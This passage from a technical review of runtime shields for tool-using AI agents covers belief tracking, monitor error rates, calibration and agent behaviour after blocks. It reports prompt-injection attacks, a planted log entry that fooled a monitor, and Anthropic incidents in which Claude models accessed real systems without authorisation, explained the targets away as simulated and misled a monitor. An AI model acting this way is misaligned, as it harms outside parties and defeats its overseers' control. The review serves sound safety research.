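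This is still not a full belief, because the calculation runs forwards from the starting facts and has no step like Bayes' rule for revising them when a later output is surprising. If "verify" returned "missing", a belief would put all the probability on L, but here someone would have to write a rule for changing the earlier estimate.

The tests used recorded or simulated tasks, including 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 agent runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues excluded larger tasks because they needed the exact worst case for comparison. With a 20% risk limit on the shell commands, the monitor blocked the same calls the exact method would have blocked. A monitor that rounded each fact to yes or no caught 72% of those calls, and one that assumed independence caught 60%. Decisions took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for both kinds of task.

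These scores measure how well the monitor reproduces the worst-case calculation. They don't measure how many leaks it would prevent, because the error rates were random numbers and a call counted as unsafe if its worst-case risk was above the limit. The worst-case estimate can also become too high to be useful in long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with about 64% if those chances are independent.

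### What monitors catch in recorded attacks

Written rules also require the agent's log to contain the events they mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* by running monitors on recorded logs, without running any agents. Some logs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in emails and other content that an agent reads. Others came from STAC, a set of attacks in which only the last tool call looks harmful.

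They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval or consent before a certain kind of action: destroying something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out or operating a device. The rule for destructive actions is

□ ∀a. ( destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a) )

Here □ means "always" and ♦ means "at some earlier time". MonPoly, an existing program, checked the STAC logs against the rules, and two independent monitors gave the same result. The monitor's state is the history of events. It identifies events by matching tool names against lists of words, and in a separate check this matching gave the right category for 47 of 54 names.

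| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks in AgentDojo | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless runs in AgentDojo | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attacks in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Unsafe runs in R-Judge | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| Safe runs in R-Judge | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

R-Judge is a more varied collection of runs, and many of the unsafe ones involve bad advice or private information in text, which rules about actions can't detect. A false-alarm rate of 29.3% on harmless runs is far too high for a shield that blocks calls automatically. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks but also on 79.2% of harmless runs.

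The AgentDojo logs contain no approvals because each run has a single message from the user, so the agent never gets a chance to ask. The rule "no transfer without approval" therefore fires on every transfer, and a simple list of risky actions would flag the same transfers. In τ-bench, where agents talk with a simulated user, the user clearly gives permission before the agent changes anything in 52.5% of runs.

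A rule that used more of the history fired only when an agent sent money to an account that hadn't appeared as a payee or sender in earlier account data. It fired in 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the general rule on moving money, but detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%.

But an attacker can write into the history. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like a directory entry for the attacker's account. The monitor then accepted the account as known in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by having the monitor accept an account only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. After that, the planted line never worked, and neither the detection rate nor the rate on harmless runs changed. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still get an account accepted.

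Approval can be doubtful even when the log records it. In one STAC attack, the agent calls a tool named "confirm_for_deletion" and then deletes something. The monitor counts the first call as an approval and doesn't fire. The tool's name doesn't show whether a person agreed to the deletion, but the log can only record approval as given or not given, not as uncertain.

### When two states remain possible

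Suppose a tool reports that a table belongs to "Horizon", a name a company uses for both a test project and a live product. A belief-state shield would keep both possibilities and check whether the proposed call was acceptable given both. None of the six systems does this. MENTOR looks ahead to the end of the task, but from a single assumed position in its game. The monitor of Solko-Breslin and colleagues can carry both possibilities forward, but it checks only the proposed call, not whether the agent could find out more later.

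| System | What it does when an observation leaves two states possible |
|---|---|
| MENTOR | A language model picks one label or none, and the shield follows the matching position in the game. |
| ProbGuard | It puts both in the same state if their predicates match, and uses their average risk in past runs. |
| *AgentSpec* | Each condition in a rule is either true or false. A rule can ask the user, if someone foresaw the doubt. |
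| ShieldAgent | It answers yes or no for each fact. Its weights describe the rules and not the doubt. |
| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | It keeps a range of probabilities for each fact and assumes the worst combination. |
| MonPoly, with the rules of Kekatos and colleagues | It checks whether the log contains the required event, and treats a missing approval as no approval. |

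## Can the language model's own account of hidden facts be trusted?

When a tool output leaves two states possible, asking the language model is the easiest way to get a probability for each, because it has already read every output and nobody has to write down a model of the environment. But language models often make mistakes when they update beliefs. In one incident in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 kept calling real systems simulated while it took harmful actions against them, and its written reasoning would have persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors that it was doing no harm.

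### Two ways to get a belief

An agent can state its belief in words or numbers. After "look" returns "test", it might write that the table is probably a test copy, or that L has a probability of 5%. It can do this for any fact it can describe, including those no designer foresaw.

Alternatively, a separate program can compute the belief with the Bayes update. The program needs a POMDP and can track only the states in it, but it gives the same evidence the same weight every time, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

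A designer can also have a language model label each tool output, as in MENTOR, and have a program update the belief from those labels. The model may still misread an output, but it doesn't control how much the output changes the belief.

### How a model's belief drifts

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, compare a language model's updates with ideal Bayesian ones. They measure how far a belief b is from the truth by

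Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

where s* is the true state. Ψ is zero if the belief is certain of the truth, and it grows as the probability of the true state falls. For example, if the table is live and has no backup, a belief that gives L a probability of 1 in 22 has a Ψ of about 3.1.

A perfect reasoner would have the same belief after one misleading "test" label, so Ψ can be high without any mistake. The update error c(b) is therefore the expected Ψ after the model's own update from b, minus the expected Ψ after a Bayesian update from the same b.

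Zou and colleagues assume that this error grows at least linearly once Ψ is large:

c(b) ≥ m · Ψ(b) − c₀, with m > 0

Under some further conditions, a model whose belief is bad enough provably stops getting closer to the truth on average, however many more questions it asks. This is called a belief trap. An ideal reasoner has no such trap, because new evidence never takes it further from the truth on average.

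The assumption is hard to test because nobody can observe a language model's belief directly. In one task, a model had to infer a user's taste in films and write its current estimate as a list of numbers. Zou and colleagues used the distance between this estimate and the true preferences in place of Ψ, and a standard statistical formula in place of the ideal update. In more than 150,000 samples from Qwen-2.5 models, the error tended to grow with the distance, as they had assumed. But some of the models' updates were better than the formula's, so the experiment doesn't show how far the models were from ideal reasoning.

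A program can detect some belief errors without asking the model anything. In a number-guessing game, the answers to earlier guesses rule out some numbers, and a program can list the rest. An agent that guesses a number outside this list has lost track of the evidence. Similarly, a program could detect when a database agent treats L as impossible although no output has ruled it out.

Zou and colleagues used signs like these to end training runs early, because long, useless endings led the learning algorithm to undervalue good early questions. With one algorithm, the success rate in the guessing game rose from 61% to 91%. In a circuit puzzle, ending runs at random also helped, but by less, so not all of the benefit came from detecting bad beliefs.

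Success rates also varied by model. Without this training, a small Qwen model found the hidden number in 21% of games, while OpenAI's o3-mini found it in 95%. But o3-mini succeeded in only 45% of the film-preference tasks, where the possible answers are continuous and no program can list them all.

### A Bayes filter outside the model

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) uses a separate program, rather than the language model, to track the hidden state. The program updates the belief after every action and observation, then lists the possible states with their probabilities. The language model chooses an action using this list, without ever seeing the log of earlier actions and observations. If an observation is impossible under the POMDP, the program flags it for a person to check, since the POMDP is probably wrong.

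The combined system is provably a valid strategy for the POMDP, in the sense that its choices depend only on the belief. The proof doesn't show that the language model chooses well. It also applies only if the model doesn't see the raw log, which is a hard condition for a tool-using agent to meet. A coding agent, for instance, can't repair a program without reading it. A shield avoids this problem because it can keep its own belief while the agent reads whatever it needs.

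The main test was the Tiger problem, a standard small POMDP. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent can listen, which costs 1 point and indicates the right side 85% of the time, or open a door. Opening the safe door earns 10 points and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one sound, the expected result of opening the better door is

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

After two sounds from the same side, the belief rises to 97% and the expected result to about +6.7, so a sensible agent listens again before opening.

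Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare their system with six other agents but could afford only two. One received only the latest observation, and the other kept an ordinary-language description of its belief. All three agents used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and each played 40 times.

| Agent | Opened the safe door | Average number of extra listens | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the latest observation | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
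| Describes its belief in words | 80% | 0 | −12.0 |
| Receives the computed belief | 95% | 1.45 | 3.1 |

Both comparison agents opened a door after a single sound in every run, so writing down a belief made no difference. The agent with the computed belief usually listened again, but it did better by only six runs out of 40. When Chattopadhayay and Halder repeated its part of the test with 25 runs, it succeeded in 84%. Plausible values for its average return range from −4.4 to 8.2, which includes zero and overlaps with the others' range. The paper's text says that the range excludes zero, but its table gives these figures. On a second, larger task, the three agents' returns didn't clearly differ.

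The program also had a correct POMDP, including the exact reliability of the sounds. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold without a correct POMDP.

The tests also provide little evidence about hidden states that change. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and no action in the second task changed the hidden state. The Tiger agent did no worse when the researchers removed the prediction step from the Bayes update, but the tracker in the table example needs that step after every backup.

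### Remembering more than one explanation

Agents that work over many sessions often store notes for later. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a service several times and gets timeouts. The agent stores the conclusion that the service has failed, although the service may only be limiting the number of requests. It then avoids the service, so it never discovers its mistake.

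Their system stores several candidate conclusions, each with a score. When new evidence of strength Δ supports a conclusion with score p, the new score is

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

with an upper limit of 0.99. If the evidence supports a competing conclusion, the old one's score drops to 0.25. When the agent consults its memory, it sees the candidates together with their scores, so it still has a reason to try the service again.

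In simulated household tasks, an agent with this memory succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 54% with the best rival memory system. When Liao and colleagues made the agent store only one conclusion for each fact, its success rate fell to 29%. In tests on long conversations, the true conclusion had the highest score in 88% of cases once enough evidence had accumulated.

The memory keeps alternatives visible, but a shield couldn't compare its scores with a risk threshold. Liao and colleagues explain that a language model supplies the strength of each piece of evidence, and that the resulting scores are not calibrated probabilities. The formula also treats every piece of evidence as independent, so three "test" labels of strength 0.7 would give a score of 97%, even if all three came from the same wrong configuration file.

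### Real systems described as simulated

That judgement was badly wrong in several of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The models had to find secret information on a fictional company's machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In seven runs, four Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The tests used no belief-state shield, and the models lacked the released versions' cyber safeguards.

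Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted the models' own explanations. It said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic regretted making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

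The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Early on, it reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated and continued.

To check this reading of the evidence, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool output without the rest of the log and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated only three outputs, or about 1%, as evidence of a real system. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

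The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could leave the subject out. Also, only the original model knew that its instructions ruled out internet access. As the July account points out, cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real.

A careful reasoner could therefore have started out nearly sure that it was in a simulation, but it should have changed its mind after seeing the evidence. Suppose it began at 99% and then saw ten independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The probability that the internet was real would rise from 1% to about 91%. The signs would be much weaker evidence if any good simulation would produce all ten, so a program that tracked this belief would also need a realistic model of simulations.

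Mythos 5 often treated signs that its situation was real as proof of how elaborate the simulation was. A Bayes filter can't do this, because the probability of each observation in each state is set before the observation arrives. Those probabilities may be wrong, but the filter can't change them afterwards to keep a conclusion.

The model's answers also depended on when and how Anthropic asked. Shortly after the model settled on the harmful plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged possible real-world effects. By the time it carried out the plan, almost none did. At other points, it acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic promised that the model's operators wouldn't read the reply.

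In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. A shield that relied on the model's estimate and had a 2% threshold would have blocked the action after the first answer and could have allowed it after the second, even though the model had received no new evidence.

Anthropic also looked for the belief in the model's internal activity, using a tool that translates that activity into sentences. For 19% of the actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's sentences suggested that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool can produce unfounded statements. Better evidence of this kind would also matter to regulators. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked about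 evidence other than transcripts for cases in which a model reasons itself out of a correct conclusion.

### Reasoning that persuaded a monitor

Anthropic then tested which of its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its offline monitor is a language model that reviews finished runs, reading the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Auto mode, a feature of the coding tool Claude Code, is a shield because it checks each proposed call before the call runs. The table shows the share of actions that each would have flagged or blocked.

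| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with the agent's reasoning | about 1% | about 50% | flagged the incident |
| Offline monitor, without the reasoning | about 50% | not reported | no flags |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the agent's reasoning that the environment was simulated and the actions were therefore permitted. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the same actions.

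A program that tracks hidden state should update its estimate from tool outputs, not from the agent's explanation of them. The agent draws its conclusions from the same instructions and outputs that the program already has. If the program counted those conclusions as further evidence, it would count the outputs twice, the second time with the agent's bias added.

The case of the internal research model is a reason not to discard the reasoning entirely. The model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company it had reached was real, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident otherwise. A shield could treat such an admission as a reason to pause the agent, without ever lowering its risk estimate in response to a reassurance.

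After the incidents, Anthropic added live monitors to its test environments. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the monitors detect when a model tries to escape or obtains internet access, block the activity immediately and alert staff. Anthropic found that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gave no detection rate. Their task is easier than the offline monitor's because a program can observe whether a model has reached the internet, regardless of what the model thinks the internet is.

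### Why informing the agent is not enough

The Belief-State Engine uses a gentler design that computes the belief, shows it to the agent and lets the agent decide. Seeing the belief made GPT-4o more careful in the Tiger problem. Mythos 5 responded very differently when Anthropic replayed parts of its run with clearer evidence that the internet was real.

When the model was about to commit to the harmful plan, it said its target might be real in about 88% of replays with the added evidence, up from about 11% without it. But it still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real site or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

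The model abandoned its original route only when a tool output contained an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and not a replica. It then did so in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A reminder of which systems were in scope also lost its effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A shield that blocks the call doesn't depend on what the agent has read most recently.

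These replays are limited because they began mid-run, after the model had chosen its course, and because another Claude model made up the tool outputs in the longer ones. Newer models also behave better. In simulated exercises that could be solved only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

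### Real, but not authorised

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It couldn't find the secret information on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. It recognised that the company's website was real, but assumed the site was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network. It then downloaded and changed user records.

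When Anthropic paused the run and questioned the model, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic then asked who had given this permission, the model always said that it had none.

Anthropic also asked it to assign probabilities to three kinds of target. On average, it gave 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. By its own estimate, it had a one in four chance of attacking an outsider. Even an accurate estimate would not have protected that outsider unless something had made the model stop because of it.

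Replays confirmed that permission mattered more to this model than reality.

| Information added to the run | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was real and years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Tracking only whether the target was real or simulated would not have helped Opus 4.7, which already knew the target was real. A shield that blocked every action against a real system would have stopped it, but would also have blocked security tests that a real company had agreed to. The hidden state has to include authorisation as a separate fact so that the shield can distinguish these cases.

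A belief-state shield would have been more complex than these tests needed. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, which does not require a belief state. But some tasks need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

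A shield that tracked authorisation would also have had little evidence to use. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope, and websites rarely indicate whether a particular agent may test them. The shield would have had to hold the action and ask the people running the exercise.

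## What happens to the agent once a shield starts blocking?

A block rarely ends the run. In the table example, after the shield blocks the deletion, the agent might call "verify", try the same deletion again or look for another tool that removes the table. A shield's error rates on recorded calls therefore don't show how safe or useful the agent will be with the shield switched on. Ray (2026) proves this in *What Can Be Enforced?*, after working out what a shield can guarantee in simpler cases.

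### Rules a shield can enforce exactly

Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money under three rules:

- Never email personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list.
- Never transfer more than a fixed amount to one recipient in a day.
- Send nothing after the user has withdrawn access.

A program can check the last two with certainty. For the transfer limit, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day and blocks any transfer that would take a total over the limit. The email rule is harder to check because someone or something has to judge whether a text contains personal information.

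This paragraph assumes that all the facts are reliable. An ideal shield never lets a violation through, and never blocks or changes a call in a sequence that follows the rules. Ray proves that such a shield exists for a policy exactly when every violation shows up after finitely many calls and the shield's memory is enough to determine whether a history is still allowed. The memory can hold a few values and any number of running totals.

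One half of the proof shows how to build the shield. The shield tracks the history in its memory and blocks any call that would turn an allowed history into a forbidden one. The other half starts with any shield that meets both requirements. Given a sequence of calls, that shield blocks something exactly when the sequence breaks a rule, so its memory must be enough to recognise the allowed histories.

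The rule "every payment must eventually be confirmed" fails the first condition. If the shield allows a payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment may stop an agent that would have confirmed it.

A shield may be able to enforce a set of rules that its designer cannot analyse. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no algorithm can always tell whether the rules would ever block anything. For a restricted class of rules in which counters only go up, an algorithm can always tell, using polynomial memory. That class includes spending limits, rate limits and the rule about withdrawn access.

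The theorem takes the facts as given, so it doesn't help with a hidden fact such as whether a table is live.

### When a judge supplies the facts

Many shields use a judge for facts that no simple check can settle. The judge is usually a language model that gives each proposed call a risk score, and the shield blocks calls that score at or above a threshold. A lower threshold reduces misses, which are harmful calls that get through, but causes more false blocks.

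For any fixed information I about a call, there is a best possible trade-off. The optimal rule ranks calls by the likelihood ratio

P(I | harmful) / P(I | harmless)

and blocks those with the highest values, choosing at random for calls exactly at the cutoff. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. No other rule with the same information has fewer false blocks at the same miss rate. More information can improve the optimal rule and can never make it worse.

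A real judge may still use extra information badly. The judge in auto mode, Claude Code's shield, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the judge did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it could also read the outputs and explanations. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the judge now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved changes to code. This gives it one relevant hidden fact without the whole log.

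Auto mode also shows the trade-off in practice. Its first stage makes a quick decision, and a second stage reasons about the calls the first one flagged.

| Stages used | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both | 0.4% | 17% |

The miss rates come from only 52 actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used tasks that were deliberately vague about what the agent was allowed to touch. It found a significantly higher miss rate, particularly because the agent could make changes by editing files and the shield didn't check those edits.

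### Why calibration can end in blocking everything

As with the learned filters described earlier, a designer can set the threshold by conformal prediction from n examples of harmful calls. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score in this position, counting from the lowest:

k = (n + 1) · δ, rounded down

If k is zero, there is no such score, and the shield can guarantee the target only by blocking every call.

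Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary user requests and 35 attackers' instructions from AgentDojo. The judges saw only the text of each instruction, without a tool call or any history. Given an ordinary request and an attack, they ranked the attack as riskier 66% to 86% of the time, and larger models were not consistently better.

Calibration used half of the attacks, so n was 17 or 18. With a 5% target, k is then 0.9 or 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so all 23 shields blocked everything. The quality of the judge made no difference, because with any judge, calibration would have needed at least 19 harmful examples for the shield to allow anything.

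With a 10% target, k is 1, and the threshold is the lowest score among the calibration attacks. A single harmless-looking attack can pull the threshold below the scores of most harmless requests. The shield that used Gemma-2-9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of harmless requests. With a 20% target, it missed about 14% of attacks, but the sample was so small that the true rate could have been as high as 26%.

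Calibrating a shield for long runs requires far more examples. To keep the total risk over 20 calls below 5%, a designer can divide the target evenly into 0.25% per call, which requires 399 harmful examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids this division, but the recorded runs must resemble those in which the shield will operate.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) reports better results with separate thresholds for different fields of a tool call. These thresholds kept violations within a 2% target in all 24 tests on tools absent from the calibration data. But thresholds calibrated on attacks that copied text word for word failed on reworded attacks, where violation rates averaged 4.8% and reached 60%. More generally, an attacker who can manipulate the text a judge reads may lower the scores of harmful calls, so a guarantee based on ordinary data doesn't cover such attacks.

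### Two agents that differ only after a block

All these calculations assume that the next call doesn't depend on the shield. Ray uses two imaginary systems, A and B, to show what can go wrong with this assumption. In both, the agent makes at most two calls and the judge gives every call the same score.

In both systems, the first call is harmful with probability q. If the shield allows that call, the second call is always harmless. The two systems therefore behave identically without a shield, and the judge has the same error rates in both.

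Systems A and B differ only when the shield blocks the first call. In A, the agent's next call is harmless. In B, the agent tries something else, which is harmful with probability p.

Suppose the shield must prevent all harm. The scores tell it nothing, so it has to block the first call in both systems, and this call is harmless with probability 1 − q. In system A, the shield can then allow the second call. In system B, it has to block that one as well. The expected number of false blocks per run is therefore

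- 1 − q in system A
- (1 − q) + (1 − p) in system B

If q is 10% and p is 20%, there are 0.9 false blocks in A and 1.7 in B. Recordings of unshielded runs contain no blocks, so a designer can't use them to tell A from B, no matter how many there are.

The missing information has to come from runs in which someone intervenes. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) randomly chose whether to check an agent's work partway through a task. From a fairly small number of these runs, they estimated whether a check at a given point improves the final result. The effect varied substantially with the agent's action and situation. Similar trials of a shield should be run in a simulated environment, because randomly choosing not to block an action could allow real harm.

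### Finding the best shield when the response is known

If the designer knows how the agent responds to blocks, and the model is finite, linear programming can find the best shield. The hidden state then includes both the agent's memory and the environment, and the shield tracks a belief over both.

Let mₜ(b, d) be the probability that a run reaches belief b at step t and the shield then makes decision d, which is either "allow" or "block". The program chooses these probabilities so as to

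minimise Σ mₜ(b, d) · cₜ(b, d)

subject to Σ mₜ(b, d) · rₜ(b, d) ≤ δ

Both sums run over all steps, beliefs and decisions. The term c is the expected number of harmless calls a decision blocks, r is the probability that the decision leads to the run's first harm, and δ is the limit on total risk. The program minimizes the expected number of false blocks while keeping the total risk of harm within δ.

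The probabilities also have to fit together from one step to the next:

Σ mₜ₊₁(b′, d) = Σ mₜ(b, d) · K(b′ | b, d)

The left side sums over both decisions at belief b′. The right side sums over every way of reaching b′, where K is the probability that decision d at belief b leads to b′. The agent's response to a block enters the calculation through K.

Ray takes this method from earlier work on POMDPs with constraints. The best solution never needs more than two fixed strategies, one of which the shield picks at random at the start of each run. At each step, the strategy blocks a call if

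λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the call is harmful, λ is the penalty for harm and w is the penalty for a false block. Γ is the expected future penalty after a block minus the expected future penalty after allowing the call. If blocking tends to lead the agent to make worse calls, Γ is larger and the shield needs stronger evidence of harm before it blocks.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

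Ray applies this to a two-step model. In 40% of runs, the first call gets a high score and has an 80% chance of being harmful. In the other 60%, it gets a low score and has a 20% chance of being harmful. The run ends if the shield allows the call. If the shield blocks it, the agent makes one more call, which always gets the low score.

This second score does not show that the second call is harmful 60% of the time after a blocked high-scoring call but only 2% of the time after a blocked low-scoring call.

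The next table gives the contribution of each choice to the overall result, taking into account how often each first score occurs.

| First score | What the shield does | Probability of harm | Expected false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | allows the first call | 0.32 | 0 |
| High | blocks the first, allows the second | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| High | blocks both | 0 | 0.24 |
| Low | allows the first call | 0.12 | 0 |
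| Low | blocks the first, allows the second | 0.012 | 0.48 |
| Low | blocks both | 0 | 1.068 |

Suppose the total probability of harm must not exceed 5%. A shield that uses the whole history blocks both calls after a high score. After a low score, it allows the first call about 35% of the time, and otherwise blocks it and allows the second. This shield averages 0.551 false blocks per run.

A shield that uses only the current score and the step number can't distinguish fairly safe second calls from dangerous ones, so its best strategy is to always block the second call. In about 58% of runs it has to block everything, and the cost rises to 0.863.

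A shield with a fixed threshold can't distinguish a low-scoring first call from a second call, so it must allow both or block both. To stay within the limit, it blocks everything in about 86% of runs and uses the higher threshold in the rest, at a cost of 1.137.

This is direct evidence for the value of beliefs. A belief keeps everything in the history that matters for the decision, so a shield that tracks one can match the 0.551 with fewer than half the false blocks of the fixed threshold. But the evidence comes from a toy model. Ray chose the numbers so that the second score would hide the difference, and the shield has an exact description of how the agent responds to a block. The model doesn't estimate those responses for any real agent.

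### Rerunning an agent with the shield on

Ray also tested a real agent, Qwen2.5-7B, against AgentDojo's planted instructions. The judges were the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (3B and 7B). Each setting covered 949 runs, or episodes.

| Shield | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 3B judge, lower threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
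| 7B judge, higher threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The stricter shield prevented most attacks but blocked nearly four calls in five. Much of this blocking prevented no attacks, because in the 560 office tasks none succeeded even without a shield. The stricter shield still blocked 85% of calls in those tasks and cut the completion rate from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter shield had no statistically significant effect on attacks overall.

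A separate test suggests that the strict shield succeeded because it blocked so many calls. Ray gave the judges 123 pairs of identical calls. In each pair, the user had asked for one call, and the instruction for the other, unauthorised call came from a tool's output. The 3B judge scored the unauthorised call higher in only 15 pairs and scored both calls the same in the other 108. The 7B judge scored the unauthorised call higher in 116 pairs.

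To see whether blocking could also cause attacks to succeed, Ray reran the 389 tasks in which attacks could succeed and compared the results task by task. With the strict shield, 34 attacks succeeded only when the shield was off and 5 only when it was on. With the lighter shield, 29 succeeded only when it was off and 22 only when it was on. Ray attributes the 5 and the 22 to blocks that changed the agent's later actions. Some of them may be ordinary variation between runs, because the unshielded agent fell for 45 attacks the first time it ran these tasks and 38 the second.

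The agent and the judges were small models, and these numbers may not carry over to current agents, which are much harder to hijack. In outside tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, planted instructions succeeded in 0.09% of attempts against its latest models with auto mode off.

### What agents do after a refusal

In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) followed individual blocks to the end of the run. They tested AttriGuard, an existing shield that tries to detect calls that come from planted instructions. The agent went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 correct blocks of unauthorised calls, but it never recovered after any of the nine mistaken blocks of authorised calls. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a false block can make the whole task fail.

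After some blocks, a flaw in the tested version of the shield let the agent's next calls through without the usual check. Of 168 sensitive calls, 18 skipped the check this way, and two of those did what the attacker wanted.

Agents often repeat the blocked call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested five Qwen models on customer-service tasks with a shield that checks formal rules. One model made 271 blocked calls, which attempted only 141 different actions. Agents repeated themselves less when the shield gave reasons for blocking a call, as MENTOR does.

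| Shield | Blocked calls | Blocked actions later carried out properly | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72.7% |
| Refuses without a reason | 983 | 34 of 620 | 68.9% |
| Names the broken rule and gives a hint | 719 | 48 of 526 | 70.9% |

Even with a hint, the agents later carried out only 9% of the blocked actions in a permitted way, though some of the others were actions they should not have taken at all.

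Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) report worse results in *The Verifier Tax*. They added a planning step and a language model verifier to agents with 9 and 20 billion parameters, which made the agents use 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. After a block, agents completed the task in about a fifth of runs at best, and in the harder tasks they almost never did so while following all the rules. Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant experimental finding about enforcement. But the agents completed only 21.3% of runs in which nothing went wrong, compared with 18.7% of runs in which the verifier blocked something but no tool returned an error, so the blocks can explain only a small part of the failures.

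Results with other agents are mixed. In *AgentGuard* (2026), a coding agent lost harmless work in 55 of 300 runs with a shield, mainly because it gave up on tasks it could still have finished safely. A shield raised task success in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) because it blocked calls that would have damaged data beyond repair.

When auto mode blocks a call, it gives Claude the reason and tells it to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Anthropic says Claude usually finds a safer route by itself or asks for permission.

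Handing over to a person provides limited protection. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers became less careful as they handled more requests, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty requests. A person who is consulted only after several blocks may pay more attention, but the study didn't test that.

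## What would a belief-state shield for a tool-using agent look like?

No published system appears to compute a winning region over belief supports for a language model agent. A shield needs a model of the environment and a safety rule that a program can check against that model. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language model agents typically have neither. The new design below supplies both for a small part of the environment. Nobody has tested it as a whole, but several systems from 2026 contain parts of it.

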